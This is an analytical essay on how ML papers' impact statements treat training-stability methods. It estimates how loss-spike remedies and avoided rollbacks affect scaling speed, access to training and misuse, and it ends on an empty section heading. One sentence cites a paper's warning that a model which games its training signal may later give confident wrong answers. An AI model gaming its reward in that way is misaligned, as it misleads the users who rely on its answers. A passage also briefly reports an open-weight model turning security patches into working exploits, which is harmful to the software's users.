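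*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning for reasoning on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It warns that lower hardware requirements make it "cheaper for malicious actors" to build specialised agents for phishing or for attacks on software. It also treats instability itself as a danger, since a model that has learned to game its training signal may later give confident wrong answers in financial or legal work. Papers rarely give a safety reason for wanting stable training. *LazyTrain* (2026) schedules memory use so that a single graphics processor can train a large model, and it notes that a lower hardware barrier can help people train models for harmful uses.

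All six papers in this category acknowledge that people can misuse a better training method, but only Fu and colleagues connect the lower barrier to training with stability itself. The other five refer to memory, hardware, data or efficiency in general. None of the other statements about clipping or steadier gradients, including those for AdaGC and GradientStabilizer, lists easier training as a risk.

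### Saved compute as an environmental benefit

Seven of the 24 statements present saved compute as good for the environment. Four of them also mention misuse or general risks, and in the other three this is the main benefit claimed or one of two. *DORA* states that faster training "directly reduces the energy consumption and carbon footprint" of industrial AI. It refers readers to a subsection for details, but the reference is broken and prints as two question marks.

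The reduction is less direct than they claim. A run that is 2.12 times as fast takes 47% of the time and, if the hardware draws the same power, uses 47% of the energy. But a company that keeps its processors busy can do 2.12 times as much training in the same period, which saves no energy. None of the seven groups discusses this version of the Jevons paradox. Fu and colleagues, who are not among the seven, at least recognise that their method gives users a new way to use energy.

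The main texts of stability papers tend to describe the same saving in terms of time, money and performance. *Spike No More* (2023) identifies conditions on a network's layers and inputs that prevent loss spikes. It reports that meeting them allows a higher learning rate and a better model, and expresses the hope of avoiding "wasting valuable time and computational budgets". *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), which studies how eight-bit numbers affect stability, gives cost reduction as the motivation for low-precision training, but adds that restarts after failures can cancel the gains. A developer who adopts a method for these reasons may well put the savings into more training.

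### Wider access as only good

Papers that welcome wider access usually mean access for researchers. *GradientStabilizer* expects more reliable training to "help democratize access to large-scale model training" for researchers with few computational resources. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports up to 22% faster training with eight-bit numbers, at almost the same accuracy, and releases a model with 7 billion parameters. Its authors say they "lower the barrier to entry for researchers and practitioners". They say this in the conclusion rather than in an impact statement, so the paper is not in the counts.

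Fraudsters and researchers can use the same method, though whether wider access leads to more misuse is a separate question. Claims that wider access is a benefit also need evidence, and their strength depends on the type of method. Saving memory can determine whether someone can train a model at all. *LazyTrain* ran its experiments on single processors, one of them a consumer graphics card. *AdaGC* saved 1.5% on a run of 22,922 processor-hours for its largest model, a reduction that would make training possible for hardly anyone new. Stability can still help a small group that can afford only one attempt, because a failed run uses up its whole budget. *GradientStabilizer* similarly describes tuning and instability as expensive barriers, but doesn't say how much of the expense its method removes.

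NeurIPS guidance, as Nguyen and colleagues reproduce it, encourages the one-sided view by listing "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible ways to reduce negative impacts. An author could therefore propose easier training as a way to reduce harm, even after naming it as a harm.

### Leaving the harm to users

*MicroAdam* makes this argument most briefly. After describing the lower costs, it says, "we do not have control over the neural network applications trained with it". That is true of any published method, and saying what users gain would be more useful. The optimizer is for fine-tuning, where the user starts with a powerful model that somebody else has paid to train. It reduces the memory needed to adapt that model to a new purpose, good or bad.

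Other papers give users advice or point to existing safeguards. Wang and colleagues encourage responsible data curation, evaluation and deployment. *LazyTrain* recommends data governance, access control, logging, safety evaluation and human oversight. *First Attentions Last* says existing safeguards should also work for its models. All of this may be sensible, but none of it depends on the training method. For example, clipping each tensor separately doesn't change how users need to curate data.

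Authors control whether they release code or a trained model, what they measure, and how clearly they report the size of the gain. Fu and colleagues, for example, reported their hardware and noted that they release no high-risk model. As with other small experiments, though, readers can still take the design from the paper.

### Misuse without an estimate

Six statements treat easier training as a risk, but none includes an estimate of how much the method adds to that risk. They name a harm, often spam or misinformation, but don't say whether the method makes it slightly cheaper to cause or possible for the first time. The *GRPO* statement is the most specific because it gives the model sizes and the hardware, a single machine with eight processors. But it gives no figure for what the same training would have required with earlier methods.

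Nobody can reliably predict how many more phishing messages a better optimizer will cause, but experiments often measure how much compute training takes. For AdaGC, one sentence could have reported that the method removed three spikes from a 7-billion-parameter test run and saved 4.5% of the processor time. Similar sentences could have given the 22% figure for the eight-bit recipe and the factor of 2.12 for DORA. Such figures would let a reader distinguish a minor convenience from a method that halves the compute needed for a large run. The warnings in *TetraJet-v2* and the Fully Looped Transformer paper don't indicate how large the savings are.

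### Faster scaling as a concern of its own

Faster scaling could be a problem even without misuse, because well-meaning developers might build more capable models before anyone has good methods for testing or controlling them. None of the 24 statements mentions this concern.

*Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* comes closest to discussing faster scaling, because its impact statement says it expects people to train larger models. The risk it names is "the wider access to powerful LLMs", which concerns who has such models, not how soon they arrive. *Train at Moving Edge* attributes risk to stronger capabilities in general, but it doesn't mention speed either.

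One likely reason is that authors take their examples from the form. NeurIPS lists harms such as disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, and privacy and security problems. It does not list faster AI development, and it mentions faster training only in a passage that exempts authors from discussing it. Some authors may also regard faster progress as good. The concern may still appear in statements that the searches missed. Even if the 24 statements were a random sample, there would be about a 29% chance that none of them expressed a view found in 5% of such statements.

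## Do stability gains speed up scaling? Experiments and training records

A stability gain can speed up scaling in three ways. Developers lose fewer hours to failed training, they can use more aggressive settings, such as a higher learning rate or lower numerical precision, and they can train model designs or sizes that would otherwise be too unstable. The lost hours are the easiest to measure. Judging by recent training records, avoiding them probably speeds up progress by a few months at most. New settings and designs seem to matter more, but developers usually introduce them along with other improvements, so it is hard to tell how much stability contributed.

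### How a run becomes unstable

In a transformer, the attention mechanism gives each pair of tokens a score. The network computes a query vector q for the token it is processing and a key vector k for each token it can look back at. The score is

s = q · k / √d,

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. A common account of loss spikes has four steps:

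1. The parameters that produce queries and keys grow during training. If both vectors double in length, the scores quadruple.
2. The softmax saturates. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 88% and 12%, but with scores of 20 and 0 the weaker token's weight is about two billionths.
3. A small change in the parameters can now switch nearly all the attention from one token to another. The output changes abruptly, and the loss and the gradients jump.
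4. The optimizer responds with a step that is too large, because its statistics still describe the calm period before the jump.

The last step depends on how Adam works. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each parameter by

η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and suddenly becomes 100. With Adam's default settings, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%. So m rises to 10.9 and v to about 11, and the step is 3.3 times its usual size. If v keeps only 95%, it rises to 501 and the step is about half its usual size. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, cite several earlier studies in which a shorter memory of this kind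 got rid of the spikes.

The four-step account combines findings from different studies, and parts of it are uncertain. The scores still grew when Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that treats each score separately, so saturation may harm training but doesn't cause the growth. Their experiments also deal more with slow divergence, in which the loss drifts upwards and stays there, than with sudden spikes.

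Another explanation for loss spikes doesn't depend on attention or Adam. If the loss is a valley with constant curvature λ, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by (1 − ηλ) at each step. When ηλ is 2.5, this factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. In a real network the curvature varies, and the overshooting can carry the parameters to a flatter region where training settles again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-parameter model whose loss rises tenfold within two steps and then recovers. It lists several proposed causes of spikes and leaves open which of them explains the spikes in large runs.

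Rounding can also cause failures. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers store only a few digits of each number. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart just above 1 and 4 apart near 1,000. If logits of 1 and 2 drift up to 1,000 and 1,001, both are rounded to 1,000.

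Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, link this rounding error to training runs that fail late and don't recover. They trained models with 28 million parameters at a very high learning rate. The runs with the lowest precision in the last layer failed first, those with mixed precision failed later, and those with a 32-bit last layer remained stable. In a larger experiment, with 404 million parameters and 96 billion tokens, two runs looked almost the same for most of training before the one with the higher learning rate failed. Failing this late is expensive because most of the training budget has already been spent.

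### How engineers keep runs stable

Gradient clipping, the usual protection against abnormally large gradients, doesn't stop attention scores from growing. Query-key normalization limits the scores directly by rescaling queries and keys to a fixed length before the network multiplies them. If that length is √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, no score can exceed √d, which is about 11 when d is 128. Networks usually also learn a scale factor, so the actual limit can be higher.

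The optimizer MuonClip, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced in *Kimi K2* (2025), limits scores by a different route. After each step, it looks up the highest score S in each attention head (one of many copies of the mechanism that work in parallel). If S exceeds a threshold τ, it computes

γ = τ / S

and multiplies the parameters that produce queries and keys by √γ each. With τ = 100 and a highest score of 400, γ is 1/4, so both sets of parameters shrink by half and the same inputs would now give a score of 100. Kimi K2 needed this method because its attention design never computes complete keys when the finished model is in use, which rules out query-key normalization.

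Z-loss is a common remedy for drifting output logits. It adds a small penalty to the training loss, usually 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the softmax denominator. Chen and colleagues trace the drift to the way Adam rescales each parameter separately, so they instead trained the last layer with a simpler optimizer without this rescaling. They found that this method, z-loss and other published remedies all keep the rounding error small.

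These remedies add little time to each training step. *Musec* (2026) compares the time per step of several optimizers on small language models. MuonClip was the slowest at every size because of its clipping step, but it took only about 2% to 6% longer than the fastest optimizer.

### Small models that fail like large ones

In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues looked for a way to study the training failures of large models without training large models. They showed that small transformers develop the same growth in attention scores and drift in output logits if the learning rate is high enough. Query-key normalization and z-loss, two fixes used in large models, also worked in small ones. With query-key normalization, they could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3.

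In the researchers' small models, every run with attention scores above 10,000 diverged. By fitting a curve to the highest scores at several model sizes, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross this level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model without normalization, and it diverged. Developers can use this method to find problems before an expensive run, so it contributes directly to faster scaling.

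A wider range of usable learning rates speeds up training only if the best rate also rises or the final loss improves. Wortsman and colleagues measured this range by training at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and averaging how far the final losses were above the best one. Query-key normalization reduced this average a lot, but they acknowledge that a developer who already knows the best learning rate gains nothing from being able to use worse ones. Maximal update parametrization, a tuning method, kept the best rate constant across model widths in their tests, but it didn't lower the loss or remove the need for normalization.

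### Higher learning rates and lower precision

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, did report a higher best learning rate than for the previous generation. The best batch size (the amount of data per step) was also higher. The team found this when it refitted its rules for choosing settings, having combined a new architecture with Muon, an optimizer that many developers now use instead of Adam for most of a network. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 6 billion of 125 billion.

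They also stress-tested both designs at four times the best learning rate, and the old one spiked frequently while the new one remained stable. With the new recipe, they no longer had to start with small batches and increase them gradually. The gradual start took 18.8% more steps and gave no better result. Dropping it probably saves more time than compute, since small batches need less calculation per step.

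The new model needed about a ninth of the training compute of its 397-billion-parameter predecessor. It scored higher on eight of fourteen benchmarks and at most 2.6 points lower on the other six. The factor of nine comes from using about a third as many parameters per token and a third as many training tokens. The team also changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the optimizer at the same time, and added 51 billion parameters of lookup tables, so stability can't be credited with the whole result. They tested one component separately, a gate on the signal between layers, and found that it contributed substantially to stability, but that experiment doesn't show how much compute the extra stability saved.

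The same problem affects older work. *Fast-ELECTRA for Efficient Pre-training* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a more stable method that also cuts compute by 20–25%. The method trains a language model to spot words that a smaller helper model has replaced. The saving comes from using a ready-made helper instead of training one alongside the main model. The improvement in stability is a separate benefit, but a reader who saw only the abstract might easily think it produced the saving.

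The link between stability and speed is clearer for lower precision, which speeds up training, as in the eight-bit recipe described earlier. Chen and colleagues found that lower precision in the last layer makes training fail sooner, and that their remedy keeps a 16-bit run stable. A developer who can prevent these failures can keep using the lower-precision format. However, Chen and colleagues tested models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and provoked the failures with unusually high learning rates, so the benefit for an ordinary large run could be small.

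### Designs that would otherwise break down

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Its developers wanted to use Muon because, in their earlier experiments, models learned substantially more with it than with Adam for the same compute. But Muon made attention scores explode more often, and in a test model with 53 billion parameters they soon passed 1,000. With MuonClip and a threshold of 100, the developers trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The scores hit the threshold early on and fell below it on their own after about 30% of the run.

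This is good evidence that clipping controls the scores, but weaker evidence that Kimi K2 would have failed without it. Nobody trained a second trillion-parameter model with plain Muon for comparison, which would have been extremely expensive. The developers say that scores above 1,000 usually lead to instability, and the benefit they claim depends on this being true. If so, the gain from stability equals Muon's whole advantage over Adam, because clipping let them use Muon.

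In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a direct comparison at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal, so information from early layers can reach later ones unchanged. An earlier design called hyper-connections splits this signal into several parallel streams, and the model learns a matrix at each layer that mixes them. The extra streams improve the model, but the effects of the matrices compound from layer to layer. If each of 60 layers amplified the signal by 14%, the signal would grow by a factor of 1.14⁶⁰, or about 2,600.

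Xie and colleagues force each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones and can't be larger than the largest of them. A product of such matrices has the same property, so this limit holds at any depth. To save time, they only approximate the condition. They trained three 27-billion-parameter models. In the one with ordinary hyper-connections, the loss surged around step 12,000, and the matrices amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. With the constraint, the factor stayed below about 1.6.

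| 27-billion-parameter model | Average of eight benchmark scores | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard connections | 53.1 | Stable |
| Hyper-connections, unconstrained | 56.7 | Loss surge around step 12,000 |
| Hyper-connections, constrained | 57.6 | Stable |

The unstable model still finished its training and beat the standard one on all eight benchmarks. About four fifths of the average improvement came without the constraint, though the averages are a rough summary calculated from published scores that mix different kinds of test. At this size, stability added a little to a design that already worked. Stability may be indispensable for larger models, as Xie and colleagues argue. They say their in-house large-scale training supports this, but their published comparisons stop at 27 billion parameters. The constrained design with four streams also takes 6.7% more training time.

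It is also unclear why the constraint works. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that in models trained with constraints of this kind, the mixing matrices end up close to the identity matrix, which passes each stream on unmixed. That may explain why training is stable, but it would also mean that the model does little of the mixing that the design was meant to add. Xie and colleagues had found that mixing accounted for most of the improvement in loss in the unconstrained version.

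### Better models can be more fragile

A model can perform well at the end of training even if the training was unreliable. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, argue that models can improve while their training becomes more fragile. They disturbed training runs partway through, for example by briefly raising the learning rate. In a simulated running task, one such disturbance permanently ruined a model trained with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two other algorithms had reached similar scores but withstood the same disturbance.

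That experiment shows that equally good models can differ in fragility, but not that fragility increases with performance. Zhang and colleagues ran their own language-model tests on versions of GPT-2 with 124 to 774 million parameters. For larger models, they rely on published accounts of trouble training GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, and don't compare these models with weaker ones.

The 2023 experiments by Wortsman and colleagues support the claim better. As their models grew and reached a lower loss, the results became more sensitive to the learning rate, even with query-key normalization. If this holds at larger sizes, developers will need new stability methods just to keep scaling at the same pace, and some stability gains would prevent a slowdown more than they would speed up scaling.

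### Spikes and rollbacks in large runs

The teams behind early large models such as OPT-175B and PaLM, both from 2022, improvised when training went wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, engineers at the time usually went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), skipped the data around the spike, or adjusted the learning rate. When Chen and colleagues skipped the data that set off a spike in their own small models and restored the optimizer's earlier state, they only delayed the next spike.

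Recent reports vary widely in how much trouble they describe. The most detailed, *K2-Horizon* (2026) from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six openly released models.

| Model | Training data | Reported spikes | Reported rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion parameters | 15.5 trillion tokens | None | None reported |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion | A third of its predecessor's tokens | None | None reported |
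| K2-Horizon, 375 billion | 15.1 trillion tokens | 376 | 40 |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion | 22 trillion tokens | 105 | 13 |
| K2-Horizon, 7 billion | 22 trillion tokens | 509 | 43 |

The spike counts aren't comparable between developers. The K2 Team used an automatic detector that flags any loss more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. Its count includes spikes on branches of training that the team later discarded. Kimi K2's developers relied on a plot of the loss. Some of the K2 Team's 376 spikes would probably be hard to see on such a plot. Among the spikes from the first part of the run that remained in the final training history, half lasted four steps or fewer.

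Size alone doesn't explain the differences either, since the K2-Horizon model with 7 billion parameters needed more rollbacks than the one with 32 billion. The K2 Team suspects that spikes continued late into training because most of its runs kept the learning rate at its peak throughout, instead of lowering it gradually. The largest run used gradient clipping but still had spikes.

Many loss spikes do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a language model for biology that had several spikes while training on 304 billion tokens. The loss recovered within a few steps each time without intervention. The developers found essentially the same error on held-out data in checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. The number of spikes is therefore a poor measure of how much compute a developer lost.

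Rollbacks are a better guide because they discard work that the developer has to repeat. In K2-Horizon's largest run, the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. After a spike, they usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, which they call a restart. They use "rollback" only for a return to an earlier checkpoint. Near step 199,540, the loss kept exploding after restarts from step 199,500. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared about a thousand steps later. The team then restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise reports that rollbacks restored training only temporarily. It says the spikes stopped for good only after DeepSeek also limited extreme values inside the network and added a special training mode that switched on for a while after each spike. This mode added negligible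 overhead overall.

K2-Horizon's 40 rollbacks discarded between about 17,500 and 164,000 steps in total, equal to 4% to 36% of the 450,000 steps in the final run. This range is calculated from the fact that each rollback discarded more than 250 steps, and the deepest discarded 4,217 in the first phase of training and 3,761 in the second. The three rollbacks that the K2 Team describes in detail discarded roughly 500, 2,500 and 3,500 steps. None of these figures include restarts, which each lose at most 250 steps plus the time needed to resume training.

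Hardware faults should be counted separately from training instability, because a better optimizer cannot fix a broken processor or network cable. The K2 Team expected such faults and had software that automatically relaunched the job, while a separate program monitored the loss. They group interruptions by how far the run went back, regardless of cause. But they report that 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike, so a stability gain could have prevented at most 35 of them. Some of those 35 may still have been hardware failures, since a faulty chip can produce wrong numbers that cause a spike.

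### What failed runs cost

A simple model shows how much a developer gains by eliminating failures. Suppose a successful run costs C. Each attempt fails with probability p after using a fraction f of that budget, and the developer then starts again from the beginning. The expected number of failures before a success is p/(1 − p), and each one costs fC. The expected total is

C × [1 + f p/(1 − p)].

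With p = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the developer expects 0.25 failures per success, which adds 12.5% to C and makes the total 1.125C.

If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every H months, cutting compute by a factor of F is equivalent to H × log₂ F months of progress. When H is eight, a factor of 1.125 is equivalent to about 1.4 months. The table covers different chances of failure, with each failure coming halfway through a run.

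| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected cost | Months of progress, if compute halves every 8 months | If it halves every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.06C | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.13C | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.50C | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.00C | 12.7 | 4.0 |

Better stability produces large gains only where training is very unreliable. Late failures waste more of the budget than early ones. At p = 0.2, breakdowns after 90% of the budget raise the expected cost to 1.225C, and preventing them would be worth 2.3 months at the eight-month rate. Rollbacks added between 4% and 36% to the cost of training K2-Horizon's largest model, so avoiding them would have been worth 0.4 to 3.6 months at the same rate.

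The eight-month halving time is an assumption, and some recent progress has been much faster. In 2026 the Qwen Team reported on a 397-billion-parameter model and then, in August, on a successor that needed a ninth of the compute. A ninefold reduction in at most eight months is about 3.2 halvings, or one about every 2.5 months or faster. This is one company's comparison of two of its own models. Their benchmark scores only roughly match, and part of the improvement may come from better training data. The comparison is a poor basis for estimating the whole field's progress, but it shows that the halving time could be shorter than eight months. If it is, the same saving in compute brings progress forward by less time, because other improvements would soon have delivered that saving anyway.

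Other design choices can save more compute than avoiding failures. In the Kimi K2 experiments, using a smaller share of the model's experts for each token cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of up to 1.69. At the eight-month rate, that is about six months of progress, over four times the gain from eliminating a 20% chance of failure.

The calculation leaves out several things that would lower the gain. Developers rarely restart from the beginning because they have checkpoints, and they usually change something after a failure, which makes the next attempt less likely to fail in the same way. The remedy may also slow training. The largest gap between MuonClip and the fastest optimizer in the *Musec* tests was 5.6% per step. If the remedy slows every step by that much, avoiding failures saves more time than the remedy adds only when p is above about 10%, assuming that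 failures come halfway through a run.

Other omissions would raise it. Idle processors and engineers' time cost money while a run is down, and a delay can matter more to a company than the compute. Developers who fear failure may also choose a lower learning rate or a smaller model than they would like, which holds them back even if no run fails. The formula leaves out the benefit of removing that caution, and of making an optimizer such as Muon usable in a trillion-parameter model.

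A developer can also eliminate a 12.5% loss only once. Each later model is then finished slightly sooner or costs slightly less, but stability would speed up progress year after year only if researchers kept finding methods that make new settings or designs possible.

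## Do stability gains widen access and misuse? Models of how capability spreads

Authors who warn that stable training lowers the barrier to misuse assume that cheaper training puts capable models in more hands. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of that process. A developer spends an amount of money i on training. Hardware turns the money into calculation, and training methods turn the calculation into performance p:

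p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where fₕ stands for the hardware and fₐ for the methods. As both improve, a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had applied them to methods that need less training data. Costs can fall very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

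Pilz and colleagues examine who benefits by imagining a large company that spends heavily to build the best models, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once it passes a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As training gets cheaper, the large company can afford it first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then the large company is far ahead, because the same improvements have raised the performance it can buy. Dangerous capabilities should likewise appear first at the best-funded developers and then spread.

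This basic version assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from every improvement, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop all three assumptions later in the paper, and the last two matter most for stability gains.

### The size of one stability gain

In this model a stability gain is an improvement in fₐ. Pilz and colleagues don't discuss loss spikes or failed runs, so applying their model to stability is an inference. In the earlier example, eliminating a 20% chance that a run fails halfway cuts its expected cost from 1.125C to C.

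Such a gain, which makes a budget go 1.125 times as far, widens access only modestly. If the number of developers who can afford a model were inversely proportional to its cost, a rule invented here for illustration, eight developers would become nine. Those who still couldn't afford it would wait about a month less. This estimate uses growth rates from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), which assumes that each year hardware delivers 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar and better methods make that calculation 2.8 times as effective. Together these make a fixed budget go 3.9 times as far each year, so a one-off factor of 1.125 equals about a month of progress.

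The effect on performance is also small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate on a task takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, 12.5% more compute lowers the error rate by about 1.8%, for example from 10% to 9.8%. A stability gain that makes a much better optimizer or design usable would have a larger effect, and many small gains can add up.

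To get from a stability gain to actual misuse takes several more steps, and only the start of the chain rests on measurements.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The method prevents failed runs or allows better settings | Training experiments, mostly on small models |
| Developers use the savings for earlier or larger models | Inference, though many papers state this as the aim |
| More developers can reach a given capability | The model of Pilz and colleagues, if cost was the obstacle |
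| Some of these developers have harmful aims | Inference |
| They do harm that they couldn't have done with models already available | Inference, and doubtful where good models are free to download |

### Who gains first

The assumption that all developers benefit equally fails if instability is worst in large runs. Suppose that 5% of a small developer's runs fail and 20% of a large developer's, always halfway through. A fix that prevents every failure saves the small developer 2.6% of its expected cost and the large one 11%, so it widens the gap. But failures don't always increase with size, as the K2-Horizon rollbacks showed. Average cost also doesn't capture how the fix helps a small group that can pay for only one attempt, whose chance of finishing a model rises from 95% to 100%.

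The best test of the equal-benefits assumption concerns training methods in general. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern components from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold on small models, even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested.

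They found that most of the missing improvement came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The advantage of transformers grew with compute. When the researchers extrapolated that advantage to the largest compute budgets of 2023 and included the other gains, they got a total improvement of about 3,360 times. A developer with a very small budget may have gained only a factor of 20 from better methods, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would have provided.

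This is fairly good evidence that large developers have benefited more from progress in general, though it relies on a long extrapolation from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters. The evidence on stability is much weaker. Normalization improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and transformers improved with scale at nearly the same rate with or without the newer components. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that normalization also makes training more stable and reliable, which their measure of efficiency doesn't capture. Experiments on models this small can't measure how much a trillion-parameter run benefits from avoiding failures.

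Other researchers are unsure how general the pattern is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may favour large runs because researchers were working on scaling. If so, a field with a fixed supply of compute might have found methods that favour small runs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises the possibility that progress cuts the cost of existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones, which would strengthen the access effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

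### Whether smaller developers catch up

Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns have much the same effect as a ceiling. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better hardware and methods. With these growth rates, the gap between their models' losses widens for about 3.3 years, then shrinks because each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less.

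Their own data only partly support this. They found that the gap in test scores between the best models available at a fixed low price per token and the best models overall had narrowed, but this concerns the cost of using a model. For the cost of training one, they had only the number of parameters as a rough guide, and the gap looked constant or growing. They call this result inconclusive.

Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier papers, then showed that the answer depends on how one measures capability. Accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%. On any measure with such an upper limit, the gap eventually closes, even if one developer's compute grows much faster than the other's. The length of the tasks that a model can complete has no obvious limit, and there the leader can stay ahead forever. If a measure rises with the logarithm of compute, for instance, two developers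 whose compute grows by factors of b and a each year will be

t × (log b − log a)

apart after t years, which keeps growing when b is larger than a.

For misuse, it matters whether a harm needs a fixed level of skill or depends on being better than an opponent. Fogelson and colleagues give automated phishing and reproducing a known software flaw as examples that may need only a fixed level. Many developers would eventually reach that level. An attacker who has to beat an active defence may need a model close to the best available. In either case, a one-off stability gain changes when someone reaches a given level, but not whether the gap between the leaders and other developers eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues caution that gaps can widen for a long time before they close, and that leaders can delay the others by keeping methods secret.

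Publishing a method has the opposite effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower who starts six months behind. Each month, some of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower and closes a fixed fraction of the gap between them. A published stability method would be part of that knowledge. The model can't show how much knowledge reaches the follower, because the fraction is an assumption.

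The growth rates above allow a rough estimate of one paper's effect. If a leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and a follower learns from a paper how to save the 12.5% that the leader was already saving, the follower's lag shrinks by about two weeks. If the method is new to both and helps them equally, the lag stays the same and both reach a given capability sooner.

### When developers release the weights

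The third assumption, that people use only models they have trained, is the least realistic today. Many developers publish a model's weights, the parameter values that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model without paying for the original training.

Estimates of how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four to ten months:

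| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A combined index of capabilities | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Skills relevant to hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Skills relevant to hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

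The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the second from its *Open-weight models* page. The figures from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, appear in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests. Open models lag further behind on the private tests than on the public ones, which suggests that public scores may overstate their abilities, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

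One stability gain has already spread this way. Moonshot AI developed MuonClip to train Kimi K2, and has since released the weights of later models in the series without restrictions on use. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.2 of December 2025 (153.7), though the uncertainty is several points. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can download the weights and doesn't need MuonClip, a cluster or any knowledge of loss spikes.

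The misuse can be serious. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A stability gain that makes training 10% cheaper hardly matters to an attacker, but matters more to the developer, who may be able to release a better model, or the same model a few weeks earlier.

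AISI warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. The lag gets shorter if a stability gain helps open-weight developers more than closed ones, and may get longer if a closed developer keeps the method secret. Someone who writes an impact statement usually can't know which will happen, but can say whether the paper includes code, weights or only a description.

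### Saved compute and energy use

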